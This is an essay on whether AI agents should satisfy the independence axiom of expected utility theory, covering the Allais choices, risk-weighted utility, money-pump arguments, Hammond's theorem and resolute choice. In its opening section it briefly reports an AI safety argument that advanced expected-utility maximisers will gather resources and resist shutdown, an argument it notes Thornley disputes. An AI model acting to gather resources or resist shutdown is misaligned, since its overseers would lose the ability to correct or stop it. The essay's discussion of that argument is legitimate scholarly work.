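# Should AI agents obey the independence axiom when they choose under risk?

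## The axioms, the theorem and the Allais choices

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk, where outcomes depend on chance and the agent knows the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the theory's slogan as choosing the act with the highest expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number that represents how much the agent wants it. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in 1944. Their theorem, as textbooks now state it, derives the rule from four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences. Most of the controversy since then has been about one of them, the independence axiom.

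Much work on artificial agents takes the rule as its starting point. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise its expected numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a goal must satisfy the four axioms, among other conditions, before a reward signal of the usual kind can express it. Some writers on AI safety go further and argue that sufficiently advanced systems will end up maximising expected utility, and will therefore tend to gather resources and resist attempts to shut them down. Thornley attacks this argument in *There are no coherence theorems*. Whether anything is wrong with an agent that breaks independence therefore matters both for how we train agents and for how we expect advanced ones to behave.

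### Four conditions on preference

A lottery, or gamble, is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A sure outcome is a lottery with one outcome of probability 1. Lotteries can also be prizes in other lotteries. If A and C are lotteries, pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The theory treats this compound lottery as identical to the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities, regardless of how many stages the compound lottery has or when the agent learns the result.

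The axioms are easiest to see with the prizes that Bowling and colleagues use, an apple, a banana and some chocolate.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It may want the apple more than the banana, or like them equally, but it may not lack a view.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. An agent that ranks apple over banana and banana over chocolate ranks apple over chocolate.
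- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B. For a suitably weighted coin, it is indifferent between a sure banana and a flip for apple or chocolate.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then it prefers a chance p of A and otherwise C to the same chance p of B and otherwise C, whatever C is. An agent that prefers apples to bananas prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an equally weighted coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Where it is indifferent between A and B, it is indifferent between the mixtures.

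Whether completeness is a demanding axiom depends on what a preference is. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, the axiom holds automatically, since the agent has to pick something. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, and an agent may have no judgement on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. Thornley distinguishes this lack of preference from indifference by asking whether a small improvement to one option would settle the choice. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gains an eleventh, while someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may stay torn when the egg comes with a dollar.

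The case for independence rests on the fact that the branches of a lottery exclude one another. A diner's preference for red wine over white can reasonably depend on the dish, because the diner consumes both. Nobody gets both the heads prize and the tails prize. If the coin lands tails, the agent gets chocolate whichever coin it chose; if it lands heads, the agent gets an apple or a banana, and it has already said which it prefers. It is hard to see what the chocolate could have to do with it. (A different condition with a confusingly similar name, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, concerns a third option on the menu. The chocolate here sits inside both lotteries.)

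### From the axioms to a number

By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, defined on outcomes, such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected value of u. The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so it can be changed only by multiplying it by a positive constant and adding any constant.

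An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how preferences determine utilities. Someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Continuity implies that they would find some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as Bangkok. If that gamble gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, and we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. A scale with Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5 would represent the same preferences.

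Independence then does the heavy work. Take a lottery with an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. Because Bangkok is exactly as good as the 3/4 lottery, independence lets one swap the latter in for Bangkok without changing how good the whole is. The result is a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, and 3/8 is the expected utility of the lottery one started with. The same manoeuvre works for any lottery. Replace each outcome x₁, …, xₙ by its equivalent mixture of the best and the worst outcome, and the whole collapses into a single chance of the best:

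p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Independence also implies that the agent prefers a larger chance of the best outcome to a smaller one. So the agent ranks lotteries by this sum, which is their expected utility.

Each probability appears once in that sum, multiplied by a constant, which is what people mean when they say that independence makes preferences linear in probability. Moving one percentage point of probability from "nothing" to "a million dollars" adds 0.01 × [u($1M) − u($0)] to the sum, whether the chance of the million rises from 0 to 1 per cent, from 10 to 11, or from 99 to 100. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* points out that an agent that satisfies the other axioms but drops independence can still assign a number to every lottery and choose the lottery with the highest number. That number may not be linear in the probabilities.

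The theorem is not about losses or exploitation, though people often cite it as if it were. There is a separate argument that an agent who breaks an axiom will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off than it could have been for free (a "money pump"). As Thornley insists, that argument is not a theorem, because it needs substantive premises about how agents choose, which someone may reject. The equivalence above holds whether or not those premises are true.

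### What the number measures

"Utility" has two meanings in this debate, and they diverge specifically in choices under risk. The representational reading defines u as whatever function reproduces the agent's choices among lotteries. The achievement reading defines u as a measure of how far an outcome fulfils the agent's goal.

Suppose an agent has to rescue books from a flooded library of 100 volumes, and every book counts the same. It can save 40 for certain or take an even chance of saving all 100 or none, and it chooses the certain 40. On the representational reading, this choice is acceptable because some utility function fits it. For example, if u(0) = 0, u(40) = 0.6 and u(100) = 1, the safe option has a utility of 0.6 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5. On the achievement reading, the utility of an outcome has to match the degree to which it fulfils the goal. Saving 40 of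 the 100 books is therefore worth 0.4, and the agent has made a mistake because the gamble is worth 0.5.

The agent in this story shows pure risk aversion, meaning caution about a good that its diminishing value doesn't explain, since the fortieth book was worth as much as the first. Expected utility theory forbids such caution only if utility measures achievement, and the axioms don't justify that reading. They yield a function fitted to the agent's choices among gambles, so the function already includes the agent's attitude to risk. The HET Website's *The Early Debates* describes treating that function as a measure of preference as a common and misleading step. *On The Independence Axiom* similarly objects that the slogan sounds like an instruction to average how much one values each outcome, which is right only where the agent's attitude to gambles happens to match the curve of its values.

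An agent can therefore be risk-averse about books or money to any degree and still satisfy independence, provided that one fixed utility curve accounts for all its choices. The famous counterexamples to the axiom are choices that no such curve can fit.

### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known of these in 1953. In one choice, the agent picks between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the other, the agent picks between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise.

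| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Mixed gamble | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| 11% chance of $1M | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| 10% chance of $5M | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Most people take the sure $1M in the upper pair and the 10% chance of $5M in the lower pair. Each choice looks sensible alone, but together they violate independence. Within each pair, the last column pays the same for both options, $1M in the upper pair and nothing in the lower. The options differ only on tickets 1 to 11, where both pairs offer the same choice between a certain $1M and a 10-in-11 chance of $5M. Under independence, an agent who prefers the certain $1M on those tickets must also prefer the 11% chance of $1M to the 10% chance of $5M, and an agent who prefers the 10-in-11 chance must also prefer the mixed gamble to the sure $1M.

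The algebra confirms that no utility function will help. Preferring the sure million to the mixed gamble requires

u($1M) > 0.89u($1M) + 0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0),

which simplifies to 0.11u($1M) > 0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0). Preferring the 10% chance of $5M to the 11% chance of $1M requires the same inequality with its sign reversed.

One may conclude that most people are irrational, or that the axiom is wrong. *On The Independence Axiom* defends their choices. It argues that the 89% the two options share matters in the upper pair because it helps to make up a guarantee, which the agent gives up by taking the mixed gamble. The lower pair has no guarantee to give up. On this view, an agent faces the whole distribution when it chooses, so it should judge the distribution as a whole. A defender of independence will reply that the agent draws only one ticket. As the table shows, if it is among tickets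 12 to 100, the choice within the pair made no difference, and if it is not, the agent faced the same choice both times. The disagreement is about whether a feature of the whole lottery, such as certainty, can matter in itself, or only through what the agent gets in each case.

### A rule that fits the common pattern

A rival rule makes the features of the whole lottery matter in a disciplined way. The economist John Quiggin put forward a theory of this type in 1982 under the name of rank-dependent utility, and the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended it as a standard for rational agents, under the name of risk-weighted expected utility. Rank the outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ. Start from the utility of the worst, which the agent gets come what may, and add each improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much:

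u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The function r never decreases as the probability rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r(p) lies below p, the agent discounts improvements it might not get, and so gives extra weight to the lottery's worse outcomes. If r is zero for every probability below 1, only the worst outcome counts. This is the "maximin" criterion, from which the philosopher John Rawls derived his theory of justice. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, describes maximin as a limiting form of rank-dependent weighting.

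With r(p) = p², u($0) = 0, u($1M) = 1 and u($5M) = 2, the sure million is worth 1. The mixed gamble offers a 99% chance of at least $1M and a 10% chance of $5M, so its value is 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, and the agent prefers the sure million. In the lower pair, the 11% chance of $1M is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and the 10% chance of $5M is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so the agent prefers the chance of $5M. With the same utilities, an expected utility maximiser would take the mixed gamble (1.09 against 1) and the 10% chance of $5M (0.20 against 0.11).

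The agent's preference switches because the weight of giving up ticket 1 changes. In both choices, giving it up lowers the probability of getting at least $1M by one percentage point. Under r(p) = p², that point has a weight of 0.0199 when the probability falls from 100% to 99%, but only 0.0021 when it falls from 11% to 10%. In return, the agent gets a 10% chance of moving up from $1M to $5M, which has a weight of 0.01 both times. The trade is therefore worth making only in the second case.

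The rule still satisfies independence among gambles in which the possible cases have the same order from worst to best, a weaker condition called comonotonic independence. The order changes in the Allais choices, because tickets 12 to 100 are better than ticket 1 in the mixed gamble but are the worst tickets to draw in the gamble with an 11% chance of $1M.

### Redescribing the outcomes

Another response is to keep both the common choices and the axiom, and to argue that the table describes the outcomes wrongly. Someone who turns down a sure million and ends up with nothing feels a regret that losing on a long shot does not cause. The $0 on ticket 1 of the mixed gamble should therefore be "$0 and regret", an outcome that does not appear in the lower pair. Tickets 1 to 11 then no longer present the same contrast in both pairs, so independence does not apply.

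With the utilities used above, the mixed gamble is worth 1.09 before regret. For a 1% chance of regret to bring that below 1, the regret must be more than nine times as large as the difference in utility between having nothing and having a million. If $5M is worth only 1.15, a regret of just over half that difference is enough. The reply is therefore plausible for people to whom the extra four million means little, but strained for everyone else.

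A better case involves fairness. The economist Mark Machina describes a parent with one indivisible treat and two children. The parent is indifferent as to which child gets it but would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Independence implies that a mixture of two equally good outcomes is as good as each of them, so the parent violates the axiom. The risk-weighted rule does not allow this preference either, because the difference in utility between the two outcomes is zero whatever weight it gets. Redescribing the outcomes easily removes the violation. "This child gets the treat after a fair toss" and "this child gets the treat because the parent picked it" are different outcomes, and the parent has a good reason to care about the difference.

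Koch, Imai and Strzalecki turn the idea into a general theory in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (August 2026). They let utility depend on the decision, its result, and what the alternatives would have produced. A doctor might, for example, count a death that a new drug causes as worse than a death that it would have prevented. They prove that preferences over outcomes described this way can satisfy all four axioms, and they apply this to a variant of the Allais choices that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested in 1979. Most subjects preferred a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. In terms of money alone, each option in the second pair is a 25% chance of getting the matching option in the first pair and a 75% chance of nothing, so independence requires the same preference in both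 pairs. Once the description of an outcome includes the option chosen and the result forgone, the 75% chance of nothing no longer leads to the same outcome under both options, and the axiom does not require the two preferences to match.

Koch and colleagues give an example of a utility function that produces the pattern, taken from regret theory. It adds 1 − exp(−λd) to the money received, where d is how much more the chosen option paid than the other. They report that the pattern appears when λ is at least 0.003. At 0.003, though, missing out on $3,000 is as bad as losing about $8,100, and missing out on $4,000 is as bad as losing more than $160,000. Somewhat smaller values of λ also produce the pattern and imply milder regrets. The example shows that such preferences are consistent, but it leaves open whether anyone has regrets of that size or ought to.

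The repair is also limited, because the violations can return when Koch and colleagues translate the enlarged preferences back into preferences over ordinary results. One of their examples has three lotteries, each with three equally likely payoffs: 2, 4 or 9; 1, 6 or 8; and 3, 5 or 7. An agent that cares only about beating the alternative prefers 2-4-9 to 1-6-8, 1-6-8 to 3-5-7, and 3-5-7 to 2-4-9, because the preferred lottery in each pair has a 5/9 chance of paying more. These preferences form a cycle, so they violate transitivity. An agent that judges every option against one fixed list of alternatives avoids the cycle, but it may still break independence.

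The oldest objection to redescription is that if any difference in circumstances may count as a difference in outcome, no behaviour could break an axiom, and the axioms would not be requirements of rationality. Gustafsson (2022) raises this objection in *Money-Pump Arguments*, even though he defends the axioms. Someone who has just paid to get back what they already owned could claim that they wanted to pay for it when they could have kept it for free.

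The main answer comes from the philosopher John Broome, who limits what may go into the description of an outcome. He counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson adopts a similar rule, under which outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He gives the example of a person who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. The cycle disappears if staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home when the alternative was Rome. Gustafsson thinks the difference in alternatives alone does not justify this distinction, but cowardice might. One can then ask whether the person's preferences about cowardice are coherent.

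Broome's limit keeps the independence axiom from being empty, but the axiom then settles nothing without a prior judgement about which differences may matter, and the parties to the Allais dispute disagree about that judgement. The fair toss clearly counts as a difference that may matter. An unpleasant feeling of regret also counts, since people may rationally want to avoid unpleasant feelings. The bare fact that one could have had a million is a much more doubtful case, and an artificial agent that feels nothing can appeal only to that fact. Redescription also fails to capture the agent with r(p) = p², because its caution concerns the spread of the lottery and is not a reaction to any outcome in it. If that agent is rational, independence is not a requirement of rationality.

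### Rationality, prediction and design

The question of whether AI agents should obey independence can mean three things. The first is whether rationality requires the axiom, so that an agent who violates it makes a mistake by its own standards. The second is whether AI systems will come to satisfy the axiom as training and competition make them more capable. Thornley observes that philosophers use money pumps to argue for the requirement, while writers on AI safety use them to argue for the prediction. Establishing one need not establish the other, since people have gone on making the Allais choices, which violate independence, for seventy years. The third question is whether designers should build the axiom in. They might want an agent that is more cautious than independence allows, even if such caution is a mistake, or one that obeys independence even if neither rationality nor training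 requires it.

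## How breaking independence can lead to a sure loss

The standard argument that rationality requires independence is about choices made in sequence. An agent that makes the Allais choices one at a time gets what it picked and loses nothing by it. A sure loss becomes possible when the agent learns part of a lottery's result and can then choose again.

### The first Allais choice as a decision tree

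A decision tree shows, in order, the choices and chance events that an agent may face. The first Allais choice can be turned into a decision tree. Suppose an official draws one of the 100 tickets and at first announces only whether its number is between 1 and 11 or between 12 and 100. If it is between 12 and 100, which has an 89% chance, the agent gets $1 million and nothing more happens. If it is between 1 and 11, the agent chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

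Before the draw, the agent can choose between two plans. The safe plan is to take the million if the choice comes up, which yields $1 million on every ticket. The risky plan is to take the gamble instead, which yields the mixed gamble from the first Allais choice.

The risk-weighted agent from the Allais example has r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Before the draw, it values the safe plan at 1 and the risky plan at 0.9901, so it prefers the safe plan. If it learns that the ticket is among the first eleven, it values the gamble at (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.653 and the million still at 1, so it now prefers the gamble.

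The agent's utilities and r are the same at both points, but the probabilities have changed, and r does not scale their weights by the same factor. Before the draw, as in the first Allais choice, the risk of ending with nothing has a weight of 0.0199 and the chance of moving up to $5 million has a weight of 0.01. On the 11% branch, the risk of ending with nothing rises to 1/11 and its weight to 0.174, about nine times as large as before. The chance of moving up rises to 10/11 and its weight to 0.826, more than eighty times as large. For an expected utility maximiser, both weights grow by the same factor, 100/11, so reaching the branch can never reverse its preference.

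### The naive chooser pays twice

A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now without considering whether it will follow through. Suppose its utility is linear up to $1 million, so that $10,000 is worth 0.01, and small losses count at the same rate. It starts with the risky plan, and a dealer offers to switch it to the safe plan for $5,000. The chooser pays, because a sure $995,000 has a utility of 0.995, which is higher than the risky plan's 0.9901.

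Then the official draws a ticket. If it is among the first eleven, the dealer offers to move the agent back to the gamble for another $5,000. The gamble is worth about 1.65 even after both fees, while keeping the million is worth 0.995, so the agent pays again.

| Ticket drawn | Result of refusing both offers | Result of accepting them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | −$10,000 |
| 2–11 | $5,000,000 | $4,990,000 |
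| 12–100 | $1,000,000 | $995,000 |

The agent is worse off whichever ticket comes up, and the dealer has risked nothing. Showing the agent all the dealer's planned offers beforehand would not have helped, because a naive chooser would have planned to refuse the second offer and then accepted it.

This result is less damaging than it looks, because it may only show that the agent should think ahead.

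### The sophisticated chooser pays in advance

A sophisticated chooser reasons backward from the last choice. It works out what it will do there and takes that as given when it makes the earlier choices. Faced with the same dealer, it foresees that it would end up back with the gamble and two fees poorer, so it refuses the first offer and loses nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* concedes that foresight also defeats the textbook money pump, in which an agent with cyclic preferences pays to trade its way back to where it began.

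A dealer can exploit the sophisticated chooser too, with a better-designed series of offers. Suppose the agent now owns a claim that pays $1 million whichever ticket is drawn. It knows that if one of the first eleven tickets is drawn, the dealer will offer to swap the $1 million for the 10/11 chance of $5 million, at no charge. Before the draw, the dealer offers to cancel that offer for a fee.

The agent reasons that it would accept the exchange if offered, so refusing to pay would in effect leave it with the mixed gamble, worth 0.9901. Paying a fee of f dollars to avoid that offer would leave it with a sure $1 million less f, worth 1 − f/1,000,000. It will therefore pay anything up to $9,900. At a fee of $9,800, it ends with $990,200 on every ticket, although it would have had $1 million on every ticket if it had refused both offers.

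The same design works against any agent that prefers A to B but reverses that preference when each is offered with probability p, with C as the outcome otherwise. In this example, A is the 10/11 gamble, B and C are both $1 million, and p is 0.11.

### Why the advance payment counts

The sophisticated chooser never acts foolishly by its own standards. Lara Buchak, among others, objects that the free million was not really available at the start, because the agent could not make its later self turn down the exchange. On this view, it is sensible to pay the fee because it protects the agent against a real danger.

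In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational given the agent's preferences, but replies that the argument is about those preferences. The agent knows everything the dealer knows, and only what it will itself prefer on the 11% branch stops it from keeping its million. The loss can't be excused by comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which two rational players can each end up worse off than they needed to be. Those players want different things, whereas the agent ranks every lottery the same way before and after the draw.

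The size of the fee doesn't matter, because an agent that pays one dollar for what it could have kept for free shows the same fault as one that pays $9,900. The book also treats it as irrelevant whether such dealers exist. It aims to show that the preferences are irrational, and it says explicitly that it is not trying to show that they have bad effects.

A technical objection to backward reasoning is that if refusing the fee is irrational, an agent on the 11% branch has already made one irrational choice and may not choose rationally from then on. Because paying the fee ends the sequence of choices, a more careful argument can avoid this problem. Suppose that refusing is not irrational. The agent would then still be rational on the branch, would know this in advance, and would expect to take the gamble. But then refusing would be worth only 0.9901, which is less than paying is worth, so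 refusing is irrational after all.

I find the sharper disagreement to be about the standard by which one judges the agent.

In an objection the book discusses, the philosopher Johanna Thoma points out that backward reasoning makes sense if the agent aims at each moment to get what it then prefers among the lotteries still open. Criticising the fee makes sense if the agent aims to do well by its preferences over the lotteries open at the start. Neither aim supports both steps. Gustafsson replies that one can accept both aims as standards, because they never conflict for an agent that maximises expected utility, and that an agent forced to violate one of them is irrational. This reply succeeds if agents must meet both standards, but someone who accepts only one can still defend the risk-weighted agent.

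### Hammond's theorem

The conflict between plan and choice does not depend on fees. The economist Peter Hammond proved this in a theorem he first set out in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (Hammond, 1988). The theorem combines two conditions. Dynamic consistency means that the agent does at each later point what it planned to do there. Separability means that a choice depends only on what can still happen. Hammond applies separability to the first choice too, so that choice depends only on which lotteries the agent can reach, not on the shape of the decision tree. An agent that meets both conditions in every finite tree has preferences that satisfy independence.

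The proof uses a single small decision tree. For any lotteries A, B and C, the agent reaches a choice between A and B with probability p, and otherwise gets C.

- At the start the agent has two plans, which lead to pA + (1 − p)C and pB + (1 − p)C. By separability it ranks the plans as it would rank these two lotteries side by side on a menu.
- If it reaches the choice, C can no longer happen. By separability it chooses as if A and B were the only lotteries there had ever been.
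- By dynamic consistency, what it chooses there is what it planned.

So the agent prefers the mixture with A to the mixture with B exactly when it prefers A to B, which is independence. The probability p must be above zero. If it were zero, both plans would lead to C, the agent would have no reason to favour either, and the same steps would make it indifferent between any two lotteries.

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, recasts the theorem in terms of regret. By regret he means regret over a result that the agent could have recognised as a mistake in advance, not over the bad luck of taking a good gamble and drawing ticket 1. His example comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who had made the Allais choices and later decided that they were an error. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 adds a radio for $93.85 because the difference looks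 small, then realises that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car. Hammond proves that an agent can avoid such results in every finite tree if and only if its preferences are complete, transitive and satisfy both independence and a matching condition for events with no given probabilities.

Completeness is easy to get in this theorem because Hammond defines preference by what the agent would choose from a pair and counts abstaining as one of the options. If preferences are judgements instead, the theorem doesn't prove that they are complete.

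The theorem also doesn't settle which condition an agent that breaks independence should give up. The naive chooser gives up dynamic consistency. The sophisticated chooser follows its plans because it plans only what it would later do, but what it gets depends on the shape of the tree. On a menu, it would take the million over the mixed gamble without paying, but in the tree it has to pay. A resolute chooser, which keeps to its original plan despite its later preference, gives up separability on the branch and gets the million without paying.

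### Which versions of independence the argument supports

The independence axiom has stronger and weaker versions, and some are much easier to defend than others. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) sorts them by the assumptions needed to defend each one.

The weakest version of independence forbids only an outright reversal, in which an agent prefers A to B but prefers the mixture with B to the mixture with A. Hammond's small tree is enough to create a problem for an agent with such preferences. If it plans to choose A, it follows the plan whose lottery it likes less at the start. If it plans to choose B, it takes the lottery it likes less when it reaches the branch. Gustafsson's argument here needs two assumptions: a rational agent never follows a plan when it prefers what another available plan leads to, and rational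 preferences never force an agent to break a requirement of rationality. The first assumption presupposes separability, since it requires the agent to compare plans at each point only by what they lead to from there on. The version with an advance payment also assumes that the agent will pay some small fee to get what it prefers.

This covers the risk-weighted agent, which prefers the 10/11 gamble to the million, but not quite everyone who makes the Allais choices. An Allais chooser who prefers the gamble on tickets 1 to 11 has a reversal in the upper pair, and one who prefers the million has a reversal in the lower pair. But an agent that is indifferent between the two, or has no preference, has no reversal.

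A second money pump catches these agents as well. Suppose that a fair coin decides what the agent holds: on heads an 11% chance of $1 million, on tails the mixed gamble. The dealer will offer to exchange whichever one comes up for the option that Allais choosers prefer, at a price of $2,000. Before the toss, he offers to call off the whole business for $1,000. The agent foresees that it would accept either exchange. Yet making both exchanges would leave its overall chances exactly as they were:

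| Result | No exchanges | Both exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| $5M | 5% | 5% |
| $1M | 50% | 50% |
| $0 | 45% | 45% |

The exchanges would cost the agent $2,000 and bring it nothing, so it pays $1,000 to avoid them. It could have refused every offer and paid nothing. Beyond the assumptions of the first money pump, the argument requires only a dominance principle: if each result of one lottery is worse than an equally likely result of another, the first lottery is worse. Buchak, who defends the Allais choices, accepts a stronger principle.

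The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires a stronger condition: an agent that prefers A to B must also strictly prefer a mixture of A and any third lottery to a mixture of B and that lottery in the same proportions. Gustafsson shows that the weaker versions of independence are not enough by constructing a theory with good, neutral and "cancelling" outcomes. A lottery's value is the probability of a good outcome minus the probability of a cancelling one, but never less than zero. The theory satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and both weaker versions of independence. It prefers a good outcome to a neutral one, but it is indifferent between a lottery with even chances of good and cancelling outcomes and one with even chances of neutral and cancelling outcomes, since both have a value of zero. Nobody would want to hold this theory, but it proves that forbidding reversals does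 not give expected utility.

A defense of the stronger version must also cover an agent that prefers A to B but is indifferent between the mixtures. We can make A slightly worse, so that the agent still prefers it to B. The mixture with the worsened A is worse than the mixture with the original A, so by transitivity it is also worse than the mixture with B. The agent now prefers the worsened A to B but has the reverse preference between their mixtures, so the first money pump applies. The transitivity step fails if the agent neither prefers one of the original mixtures nor is indifferent between them, so the argument needs completeness to rule out that case. In 2020 Gustafsson thought that money-pump arguments could not establish completeness, though his later book offers one for it.

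The requirements in *Money-Pump Arguments* are as follows.

| Version | What it forbids | Additional assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| No reversal | Preferring A to B, but the mixture with B to the mixture with A | None |
| No reversal when the common part changes | The two Allais preferences together | Weak dominance |
| Strict independence | Preferring A to B without preferring the mixture with A | Completeness, transitivity, stronger dominance |
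| Full independence | Any mismatch, including where the agent is indifferent between A and B | The same, and that the agent always disprefers a needless loss |

Giving up completeness does not help defend the Allais choices, because the arguments against them do not assume completeness. It does allow an agent to prefer A to B and have no preference between the mixtures. Such an agent violates the independence axiom, but these money pumps do not work against it.

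### What the argument assumes

1. **A tree known in advance.** The agent knows every offer that may come and the probability of every chance event. Losing money to a dealer who knows more is a sign of ignorance, which is compatible with perfect rationality.
2. **Separability.** On the 11% branch, the agent disregards the 89% chance that did not come up and any plan it made beforehand.
3. **Backward reasoning.** The agent predicts its later choices correctly and plans around them. It has to trust its own rationality only at points that it can reach without an irrational choice.
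4. **Completeness.** The arguments for strict and full independence need this axiom, along with transitivity. The argument against the Allais choices does not.
5. **A small payment that always matters.** If the agent prefers one lottery to another, it still prefers it after some small enough fee. For an agent that cares only about indivisible things, a small chance of a loss can replace the fee. The agent also may not treat "$990,200 when I could have had a million" as a different outcome from $990,200.
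6. **Dominance.** A lottery is worse if its results are worse, probability for probability. Only the weakest version of independence does without this.
7. **Needless payment as a mark of irrationality.** It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept free, even if the only obstacle to keeping it was one's own later preference.
8. **One possible case is enough.** If preferences would force a needless payment in some possible tree, they are irrational everywhere, including for an agent that will never meet such a tree.

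## Choosing a whole policy and keeping to it

The risk-weighted agent loses money to the dealer because it reconsiders its plan after the draw. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that a rational agent need not reconsider. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) he developed the theory of resolute choice, in which an agent picks a complete plan at the start and carries it out even where it would choose differently if starting afresh. If resolute choice is rational, an agent can violate independence without exposing itself to a sure loss, and the standard argument for the axiom fails.

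### One valuation at the start

A resolute chooser evaluates the decision tree once, at the start. It lists every complete plan, each of which specifies what to do at every choice it might reach. For each plan, it multiplies the probabilities along each path to find the plan's lottery over final outcomes. It adopts the plan whose lottery ranks highest under its decision rule, then follows that plan without asking at each choice which option now looks best.

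In the Allais tree, the risk-weighted agent adopts the safe plan, which it values at 1, compared with 0.9901 for the alternative. If the ticket is among the first eleven, it follows the plan and keeps its $1 million. Since it will refuse the dealer's exchange, it has no reason to pay him to withdraw the offer, and it ends with $1 million whichever ticket is drawn.

This is consistent with Hammond's theorem because the agent has given up separability. *On The Independence Axiom* originally claimed that dynamic consistency alone prevents exploitation. Thornley corrected this in a comment, because the sophisticated chooser is dynamically consistent but still pays in advance. The resolute chooser avoids exploitation by following the best of all the plans open at the start, whereas the sophisticated chooser picks only from the plans it expects to carry out.

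Resolute choice treats a whole tree as a single menu of plans, and some people who are willing to give up independence reject that step. *Does Rolling Back Decision Trees Really Require the Independence Axiom?* replies to an article in which LaValle and Wapman argued that working backward through a tree requires the axiom. It claims that most of this step-by-step analysis is proper without independence, but that turning the tree into a single choice among strategies is not. This favours the sophisticated chooser, even though that chooser pays the fee.

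### A risk already borne

Machina defended a position close to McClennen's in 1989. He objected to how the sure-loss argument treats an agent that has reached the 11% branch. The argument discards the rest of the tree and applies the agent's original preferences to what remains, as if the decision had begun there. This is harmless for an expected utility maximiser. But an agent that violates independence never valued the branches separately, so how good it considers the gamble depends on what it stood to get on tickets 12 to 100.

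Those tickets did not come up, but the agent did bear the risk. Machina compares a risk one has borne to something one has consumed, such as lunch, which still affects what one wants for dinner. The argument that the agent must now ignore the 89% chance begs the question, because it assumes separability, which the agent rejected at the outset.

His example of the parent with a single treat shows how odd it can be to ignore everything that can no longer happen. Suppose she tosses a coin and the daughter wins. If she ignores the son's lost chance, she again has to choose between handing over the treat and tossing a coin, and she again prefers to toss, so she would go on tossing for ever. A sensible parent gives the daughter the treat, because the son has had his chance.

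Machina's proposal also changes what the risk-weighted agent wants on the branch. The agent values each option there by the whole lottery that the option completes. Keeping the million completes the sure million, and taking the gamble completes the mixed gamble, which the agent likes less. It therefore prefers to keep the million and doesn't have to resist any temptation to gamble. The earlier value of 1.653 for the gamble applies to an agent that treats the branch as a fresh start.

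A defender of separability can answer that the comparison with lunch does not extend to the 89% chance of a million. Lunch leaves the diner less hungry, and the toss gives the son a fair chance, which a parent may reasonably count as part of the outcome. But an agent who had the 89% chance and missed it has the same money and the same prospects as an agent on the same branch who never had it. Machina has shown that the sure-loss argument cannot persuade someone who already rejects separability. It is a separate question whether rejecting separability is reasonable when the closed branch has left no trace.

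### What a resolute agent prefers on the branch

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice stops being plausible once someone explains how it works. In *Money-Pump Arguments* he collects six accounts of it from the literature and rejects them all.

On the simplest account, the agent on the branch prefers the gamble but keeps the million anyway. Gustafsson objects that this is irrational: the descriptions of outcomes already include everything the agent cares about, so the agent is acting against its preferences all things considered. One might reply that following the plan gives the agent a better result than never having adopted it. That is a good reason before the draw, but on the branch the alternative to following the plan is now the gamble, which this agent prefers.

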